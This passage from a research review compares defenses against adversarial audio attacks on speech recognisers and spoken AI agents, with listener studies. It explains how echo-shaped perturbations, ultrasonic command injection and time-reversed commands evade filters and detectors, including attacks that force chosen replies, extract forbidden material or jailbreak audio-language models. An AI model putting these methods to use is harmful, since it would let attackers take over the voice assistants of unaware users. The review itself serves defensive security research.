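In *Robustifying automatic speech recognition by extracting slowly varying features*, Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2021) combined a low-pass filter, which removes frequencies above 7,000 Hz, with slow feature analysis, which finds the combination of neighbouring samples that changes most slowly and discards faster variation. They trained small networks to recognise spoken digits. The WER measured against the digits the attacker wanted recognised rose from 10.46% without a defense to 44.32% with the filter alone and 94.14% with both steps. On clean speech, the WER was 0.79% without a defense, 0.80% with the filter alone and 2.21% with both.

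These figures apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the defense, since Pizarro and colleagues left adaptive attacks for later. They also trained networks on processed speech and then attacked them with the processing switched off. The WER against the attacker's digits was 11.78% for the low-pass network and 9.99% for the one with both steps, about the same as without a defense. Retraining had therefore not made the networks more resistant, and the protection came from the processing, which disrupted perturbations designed without it.

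Tao, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *FIRM*, did test attackers who knew the defense. Their defense transcribes each recording twice, once after a recursive filter that weakens high frequencies, and raises an alarm if the transcripts differ too much. They measure detection by AUC, the chance that a random attack looks more suspicious than a random clean recording, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The plain filter scored at least 0.99 against the attacks before they were adapted to it. When attackers who knew the filter moved their perturbations to lower frequencies, the score fell to between 0.62 and 0.76.

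Tao and colleagues then changed the filter's settings at random during each recording, which kept the score above 0.96. But an exact attack on the random filter would have taken too much computation, so they used an approximation. They concede that an attacker with a better model of the filter might defeat the defense.

*WaveGuard* (2021) describes another detector of this kind and compares ordinary filtering with a representation based on hearing. To escape detection, an attacker needs the target sentence in both transcripts. On an undefended DeepSpeech, the perturbation's peak was on average 45.3 dB below the recording's. When the detector weakened very high and very low frequencies, the difference was still 44.1 dB. When it converted the sound to a mel spectrogram and back, the attacker needed a much louder perturbation, only 15.1 dB below the recording.

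WaveGuard's designers attribute this 30 dB increase to the "perceptually informed" representation. That can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary recognisers use mel spectrograms too, and Shah and Raj found that they were the easiest features to attack. The conversion back to sound may matter more. A mel spectrogram contains no phase, so the detector has to estimate it, which distorts the audio. The attacker's sentence has to appear in the transcripts of both the original and the distorted audio.

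### Training a model to ignore masked noise

Shamsaie and Modarressi left the recording unchanged. Their method, Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing (PALS), adds noise during training so that the model learns to give the same response with or without the noise. They applied it to a spoken-dialogue agent modelled on Moshi, an open system that listens and talks at the same time. Such an agent keeps its microphone open throughout a conversation and answers directly in speech, so an attacker can aim for a particular reply instead of a particular transcript.

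PALS adds noise in two places:

1. In the recording, it adds random noise whose average energy in each time-frequency bin is proportional to the hearing threshold there. The noise is strongest where a hidden attack would have the most room.
2. Inside the agent's neural codec, it adds noise in the directions in which the codec's representation of ordinary speech varies most.

The training objective includes a penalty that grows as the agent's predictions with the noise differ more from its predictions without it. In normal use the agent runs without added noise, so the defense adds no overhead after training.

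The attacker knew the whole system and could fill every bin up to the hearing threshold. After each of 1,000 steps, the attack program cut back any bin that exceeded the threshold, and it restarted the search five times. The table shows how often attacks succeeded at this limit.

| Attacker's goal | Undefended agent | Agent trained with PALS |
|---|---|---|
| Force a chosen reply | 91.7% | 8.3% |
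| Silence the agent | 88.4% | 11.2% |
| Get forbidden material | 76.2% | 9.1% |

The attack used the straight-through approximation to pass gradients through the codec. That approximation worked poorly in Prescott and colleagues' tests of neural codecs, but here the attack succeeded against the undefended agent with the same kind of codec, so the codec alone doesn't explain the low rates for PALS. A gradient-free attack would have been a useful further check, because training can also flatten the gradients an attacker relies on.

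The WER rose from 7.4% to 7.7%. Shamsaie and Modarressi computed it with Whisper and listed it among measures of the agent's speech quality, so it apparently measures how clearly the agent speaks. If so, it isn't comparable with the WERs for Dompteur and FreqMask, which measure how well a system recognizes other people's speech. An automatic rating of the agent's voice fell slightly, from 3.91 to 3.82.

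Most of the protection doesn't seem to depend on the model of hearing. When Shamsaie and Modarressi left out the noise shaped by the hearing threshold and kept everything else, attempts to force a reply succeeded 14.9% of the time. Adding the noise lowered the rate to 8.3%, a worthwhile gain. The rate was 41.5% after training with plain random noise of the same power, and 19.4% after training on actual adversarial examples.

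Eisenhofer and colleagues let the attacker add any amount of noise and measured how much was needed to succeed. In the PALS experiments, Shamsaie and Modarressi instead capped the noise and counted successful attacks. They tested limits from 20 dB below the hearing threshold up to the threshold itself, so their results don't show how loud an attack must be to succeed reliably. At 5 or 10 dB above the threshold, the success rate might stay near 8% or return to 90%.

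A defense meant to force attacks into the audible range should also stop every attack at this limit. With PALS, about one attempt in twelve still worked even though the hearing model rated the perturbation inaudible. An attacker who can prepare a dozen recordings and test them on a copy of the agent would probably find one that works. Shamsaie and Modarressi don't report whether listeners could hear these attacks, so some may have been audible.

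### A guarantee far below the threshold

PALS has a mathematical guarantee, which neither Dompteur nor Shah and Raj's features have. The guarantee applies to a slower version of the agent that processes each input 1,000 times, with fresh random noise in the codec each time, and chooses the most common broad category of reply.

The method behind it is randomized smoothing. If almost all the noisy runs agree, a small shift of the input can't change the winner, because the noise around the shifted input overlaps heavily with the noise around the original. The largest safe shift is

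R = σ × z(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise and p is the share of all possible noisy runs that are sure to agree. The function z(p) converts this share into standard deviations of the bell curve.

One can only estimate p from a sample. Even if all 1,000 runs agree, that shows only, with 99.9% confidence, that at least 99.31% of all possible runs would agree. That share gives z = 2.46, so with σ = 0.25, R can't exceed σz, or 0.616, however robust the agent is. Many decisions fall short of this limit. At a radius of 0.5, the guarantee covered 47.0% of all decisions.

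The radius is a distance inside the codec, so it has to be converted into a change in the sound to support a claim about audibility. Shamsaie and Modarressi estimated how much the codec magnifies small changes to a waveform and used a factor of 3.7, which covered 95% of their test segments. By that estimate, the guarantee covers perturbations up to about 26 dB below the hearing threshold, or about 1/400 of the energy at the threshold. It covers none of the attacks they tested. The 26 dB figure isn't guaranteed either, because the codec might magnify some changes by more than 3.7.

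More samples would hardly narrow the gap. If 100,000 runs all agreed, the radius would rise to about 0.95, a gain of less than 4 dB. Reaching the threshold would require a radius about 20 times the present limit. That would take far stronger noise, which would probably obscure the information the agent needs to reply. Shamsaie and Modarressi present the guarantee as a minimum and rely on their experiments as evidence of protection against stronger attacks.

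### Deleting, reshaping or training

The three strategies treat a hidden perturbation differently, depending on where it is:

| Strategy | Hidden sound in bins with no audible speech | Hidden change to bins with loud speech |
|---|---|---|
| Delete inaudible sound (Dompteur, FreqMask) | The network doesn't receive it | The network receives it |
| Change the features (DoGSpec) | Louder neighbours weaken it | Loud neighbours weaken speech and perturbation together |
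| Train against masked noise (PALS) | The network receives it but has learned to ignore similar noise | The same |

Deletion gives the strongest protection in the first column, because attackers can't use a bin that stays empty. But they can move to the sound that remains, as they have done with audio codecs, which also discard what people are unlikely to hear. In *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) put their perturbations in the sound that codecs preserve. Their attacks succeeded 85.5% of the time on average after compression with the common Opus format at moderate bitrates.

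PALS is the only one of the three that directly addresses the second column. Its training noise is strongest around loud speech, where masking thresholds are highest and Dompteur's filter lets hidden changes through. But training on random noise only makes the model tend to ignore such changes, and an attacker searches for the exceptions. DoGSpec takes the least computation to run, and attacks on it were the noisiest in Shah and Raj's comparison. It is also the hardest to justify as a way of forcing attacks to be audible, because its design doesn't distinguish audible sound from inaudible sound.

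The published numbers aren't enough to rank the strategies. Dompteur's results are noise levels for an attacker without limits, DoGSpec's is a noise level for an attacker who tries to hide, and those for PALS are success rates at a fixed limit. A fair comparison would test every defense on the same recogniser and raise the attacker's limit step by step, from well below the hearing threshold to well above it. If a defense forces attacks to be audible, almost none would succeed up to the threshold, whatever happened above it.

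The same experiment could test filtering and training together. The filter would delete the quiet bins, and a network trained on filtered speech could also learn to ignore masked noise in the louder bins that remain. The combination might work at a lower margin than the 12 dB that Dompteur needs on its own.

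## Does audible noise give an attack away?

Eisenhofer and colleagues argue that an attack "significantly loses its malicious impact" once listeners can hear it. That holds only if someone nearby hears that something is different, finds it odd, and stops the device before it does any harm. Understanding the hidden command would also help, since someone who makes out "unlock the front door" knows at once what is wrong.

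Dompteur is designed only to make attacks audible, and its MUSHRA test measured their sound quality, not whether they made listeners suspicious. Other researchers have asked listeners about suspicion and understanding, usually to show that their own attacks were stealthy. Many of those listeners noticed a noise, but hardly any understood the hidden words.

### Noise without words

In 2018, Schönherr and colleagues tested what listeners understood when they heard the team's hidden attacks on Kaldi. Twenty-two people wearing headphones in a soundproofed room each typed out 21 recordings, which they could replay as often as they liked. Nine recordings were originals, nine were attacks, and three contained only the perturbation.

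The listeners' WER was 12.59% on the original audio and 12.61% on the attacks. They made errors even on the originals because none of them was a native speaker of English and the newspaper sentences were difficult. Their WER was far above 100% when their transcripts were compared with the attacker's sentences. The few matching words were short, common ones such as "is" and "the", which the original sentences also contained.

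The perturbations played on their own are the most relevant to Dompteur. Nobody recognised any speech in them even though nothing masked them, so unmasking a perturbation isn't enough to make it intelligible. The perturbations that succeed against Dompteur are louder and might contain more recognisable speech, but Eisenhofer and colleagues didn't ask their listeners to write down any words. Ettenhofer and colleagues did, using attacks that most of their listeners had not accepted as clean, and in the vast majority of cases people heard none of the attacker's words.

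In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, Yakura and Sakuma (2018) asked listeners whether the attack audio sounded suspicious and whether they heard words in it. They hid short phrases in four-second clips of a Bach cello suite and a pop song by Owl City. DeepSpeech transcribed the phrases correctly every time, both from a loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone and over FM radio.

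Yakura and Sakuma had 25 people recruited online listen to each of six clips three times. After the first time, the listeners said whether they had heard anything abnormal. The researchers then told them that the clip contained a voice and asked for the words. Finally, the listeners chose which of eight phrases was in the clip or answered "not sure".

| Music | Attacker's phrase | SNR | Heard something abnormal | Chose the right phrase |
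|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach | hello world | 9.3 dB | 36% | 4% |
| Bach | open the door | 5.3 dB | 56% | 4% |
| Bach | ok google | 0.2 dB | 48% | 4% |
| Owl City | hello world | 11.8 dB | 32% | 4% |
| Owl City | open the door | 13.4 dB | 44% | 8% |
| Owl City | ok google | 2.6 dB | 48% | 0% |

Altogether, 44% of the answers reported something abnormal. Nobody wrote down the attacker's phrase, even after learning that there was a voice. Given the list of eight phrases, people named a phrase 46 times and were right six times (13%), about the rate expected from random guessing.

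More noise didn't reliably make people more suspicious. In the third clip, the perturbation had almost as much energy as the music, and about half the listeners still reported nothing abnormal. So a low signal-to-noise ratio doesn't guarantee that people will notice an attack, at least in music.

The survey included no untouched clips, so some of the 44% may have reported problems unrelated to the attack. In the studies by Qin and colleagues, listeners reported noise in clean recordings in 6% to 19% of their answers. These listeners also knew to listen carefully, unlike a person sitting in a café.

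### Noise that people explain away

In the comments that Yakura and Sakuma collected, one person thought the music was "a bit fuzzy", another heard birds in the background, and a third compared it to a bad phone connection. Nobody mentioned a message. These listeners had heard the perturbation but took it for something harmless.

*SirenAttack* (2019) surveyed 200 native English speakers, of whom 38.5% found the altered recordings a little noisy and another 10.5% found them noisy. But only 7% of the participants thought the noise came from the recordings themselves. The others who heard noise presumably blamed their equipment or surroundings.

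*PhantomSound* (2023) describes a test closer to real use, in which 20 volunteers pretended to talk to a voice assistant while a perturbation played. They could report that they heard an ordinary noise, heard something strange, or understood what the sound meant. Most heard the perturbation at short distances, but fewer than half thought it strange.

Some attacks are now designed to be audible without drawing attention. *Hearing Without Noticing?*, a paper at a 2026 machine-learning conference, describes one that selects suitable music to carry the perturbation. In a study of 200 people, 55.6% took the attacks for harmless audio when they were played over the air.

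That still leaves over 40% who didn't, and several people may be in the room. If each of three listeners had a 44% chance of noticing something, independently of the others, at least one would notice 82% of the time. This is the best case for relying on audible noise, and it is too optimistic if people in the same room tend to miss the same sounds or if the one who notices says nothing.

### Perturbations shaped like an echo

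A microphone in a room picks up a voice directly, then as many weaker echoes from the walls and furniture. People are used to these echoes and rarely think about them. AudioHijack, Chen and colleagues' 2026 attack on audio-language models, uses such echoes instead of added noise.

AudioHijack cuts a recording into pieces about 0.2 seconds long and gives each piece its own pattern of echoes. Every pattern starts as a copy of the same one, measured in a real room. Gradient descent then adjusts the patterns until the model produces the attacker's response, while a penalty keeps the result close to how the original recording would sound with the real room's echo. AudioHijack also smooths the joins between pieces and restores the original loudness. *AdvReverb* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2024) developed the basic method for earlier kinds of audio systems.

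A single reflection can make some frequencies louder and others quieter. Suppose the sound bounces off a desk, travels about 70 cm further than the direct sound, and arrives 2 milliseconds late with half the amplitude. A steady 1,000 Hz tone completes two cycles in that time, so the reflection adds to it and raises its level by 3.5 dB. A 1,250 Hz tone completes two and a half cycles, so the reflection partly cancels it and lowers its level by 6 dB.

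By the earlier calculation, at a margin of 12 dB an inaudible perturbation could change the level of a bin that the filter keeps by at most 2.5 dB. The echo changes the level by more than that at both frequencies. A listener may well hear the difference but take it for the sound of a room.

Dompteur's filter would probably let most of these changes through, because an echo is strongest at the frequencies where the speech is strong, and the filter keeps those. Nobody seems to have tested this combination, but Chen and colleagues tried using WaveGuard's distortions, including a filter, to detect AudioHijack. The AUC was below 0.6 for each distortion, not much better than guessing. The researchers think the distortions fail to remove the echo-like changes.

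Chen and colleagues left psychoacoustic hiding out of their comparison because, they said, simple filtering easily removes such perturbations. They cite the Dompteur paper for this, but its results don't support so broad a claim, since the adaptive attack always succeeded at a margin of 0. Even so, their choice shows how attackers may respond to filters, by switching to changes that people can hear but don't question.

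AudioHijack's signal-to-noise ratio was between 28.6 and 30.1 dB, compared with 22.2 to 27.2 dB for the better of two attacks that added ordinary noise. For speech, an automatic quality score rose from 2.23 to 3.16. But the ratio doesn't count the real room's echo as noise, because Chen and colleagues had already added that echo to the original they compared with AudioHijack's output.

In the desk example, the reflection has a quarter of the speech's energy, so the ratio would be only 6 dB if measured against the original without an echo. A ratio of about 29 dB means that the attack closely resembles an echoed recording. This comparison is sensible if the victim never hears the original, but it doesn't show that the attack sounds like the original.

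Chen and colleagues call their perturbations "highly imperceptible", but they ran no listening test to show that people accept the echo as natural. Their ethics statement says that no human subjects took part. Listeners probably wouldn't mind an echo in a recorded meeting, but it might seem out of place in a studio recording. They might also notice if the echo changed several times a second.

### Sounds that become audible only in the recording

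Dompteur's filter estimates what a person would hear in a recording. With a voice assistant, the person hears the sound in the room, which can differ from the recording.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, exploited this difference with ultrasound, which is too high for people to hear. Ideally, a microphone's output is proportional to the pressure of the sound wave s. A real microphone also adds a small part that depends on the square:

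output = A × s + B × s²

A and B are constants of the microphone. The attacker plays a steady ultrasonic tone with frequency f and varies its strength in step with a spoken command m:

s = (1 + m) × cos(2πft)

Squaring this gives a part at twice the ultrasonic frequency plus (1 + m)² / 2, which equals ½ + m + m²/2. The term m is the spoken command, now back at its ordinary frequencies. The device then filters out the ultrasound and digitises the rest.

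For example, if the command is a 1,000 Hz tone and the ultrasonic tone is at 25,000 Hz, the loudspeaker plays 24,000, 25,000 and 26,000 Hz, and people hear nothing. The recording contains a tone at 1,000 Hz and a weaker one at 2,000 Hz. Both are inside Dompteur's frequency band, and if they are strong enough, the psychoacoustic filter keeps them too. The filter is working as intended, because anyone who played the recording back would hear the tones.

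Here the recogniser correctly transcribes a real spoken command, but a psychoacoustic filter can't guarantee that a command to a voice assistant was audible in the room. This doesn't contradict the results for Dompteur, because Eisenhofer and colleagues assume an attacker who supplies a sound file.

Zhang and colleagues succeeded against nearly all of the 16 device models they tested, including iPhones and an Amazon Echo, from distances of 2 cm to 1.75 m. Those devices are old, but researchers have kept developing the method. In *SUAD*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) fixed a transmitter under a table and sent the ultrasound through the tabletop. They activated the assistants on six smartphones with median success rates above 89.8%. *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) describes an attack that uses frequencies near the upper limit of hearing. The attack corrects in advance for the microphone's distortion,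 so it can deliver the long prompts needed to jailbreak a language model.

Defenses against ultrasound must either act before the sound is recorded or look for traces that a hearing model ignores. Zhang and colleagues recommend microphones that suppress ultrasound, and found that the iPhone 6 Plus resisted their attack well. They also noticed that the recovered commands differed from normal speech between 500 and 1,000 Hz. A classifier trained on ten recordings sorted another 14 correctly, though this is a very small test. Liu and colleagues had the phone play its own inaudible signal to garble the attacker's command, which blocked more than 98% of attacks.

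### Acting in time

Nobody seems to have measured how often people who hear an attack manage to stop it. They would have little time, since the clips by Yakura and Sakuma lasted four seconds and a command like "open the door" takes effect soon after. Liu and colleagues criticise detectors that only warn the user, because the device may have carried out the command by then. A person who first has to work out what a strange noise is, is unlikely to react faster than a detector.

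The attacker can also keep the owner from noticing the assistant's reply. Zhang and colleagues point out that a series of silent commands could turn down the volume and dim the screen.

A user doesn't have to understand a hidden command to stop it. *Can you hear me now?* (2020), a paper on comparing human and machine perception, points out that just knowing a command has been played could be valuable, because the user could then watch the device or switch it off. But the user first has to connect the sound with the device.

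That connection is harder to make if the attack plays while the user is talking, as in *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026). The paper measures awareness of an attack separately from comprehension, using 600 judgments of inaudible and audible attacks. Its results suggest that people may notice a voice without realising it is giving malicious instructions.

Asking for confirmation gives the user more time to react. When Chen and colleagues tried to make three models email the user's calendar, the attack worked 95% and 83% of the time on two of them, but only 59% on Voxtral-Mini, which often asked the user before sending the email. Asking first works as a protection even if the attack is silent, although an odd noise just before an unexpected question might make the user answer more carefully.

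### Forcing attacks to carry meaning

Eisenhofer and colleagues ultimately want listeners to hear the attacker's words, and Dompteur is only a first step towards that goal. If listeners could hear the words, a perturbation could no longer pass for an echo, a poor connection or birdsong. They mention that some existing attacks, made without access to the recogniser's internal workings, already let people perceive the hidden words if someone tells them what to listen for.

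More psychoacoustic filtering may not give an attack away, because a command can be audible but unintelligible. In *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) distorted clear spoken commands into what they describe as unintelligible noise. Their most effective method cuts the sound into slices of a few milliseconds or less and plays each slice backwards. This changes the phase of each frequency in the slice but not its strength. Many recognisers discard the phase, so the features they extract from the command stay much the same.

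The distorted commands are loud and fully audible. When they were played through the air, DeepSpeech transcribed the exact phrase in all 15 attempts and a version of Kaldi did so in all four, though Kaldi needed samples with less distortion. Dompteur's filter would probably change little, because its mask depends only on the strength of each bin, which the distortion roughly preserves. To reject such commands, a recogniser would have to depend on the features that make speech intelligible to people, including some it now discards.

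People might understand the commands. Abdullah and colleagues ran no listening test. They relied on published research about hearing and argued that a small survey of their own would produce only anecdotes. *Can you hear me now?* questions whether people hear an earlier type of distorted command as meaningless noise.

Even a recogniser that accepted only intelligible speech would still be vulnerable to ultrasound attacks, because the recording contains clear words although people in the room hear nothing.

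A fairly simple experiment would show how close Dompteur comes to the larger goal. Researchers could play people successful attacks at each margin and ask the three questions that Yakura and Sakuma used. If people began to make out "send secret financial report" at higher margins, stricter filtering would be pushing attacks towards speech. If they heard only louder noise, the filter would be making attacks more noticeable but no easier to understand.
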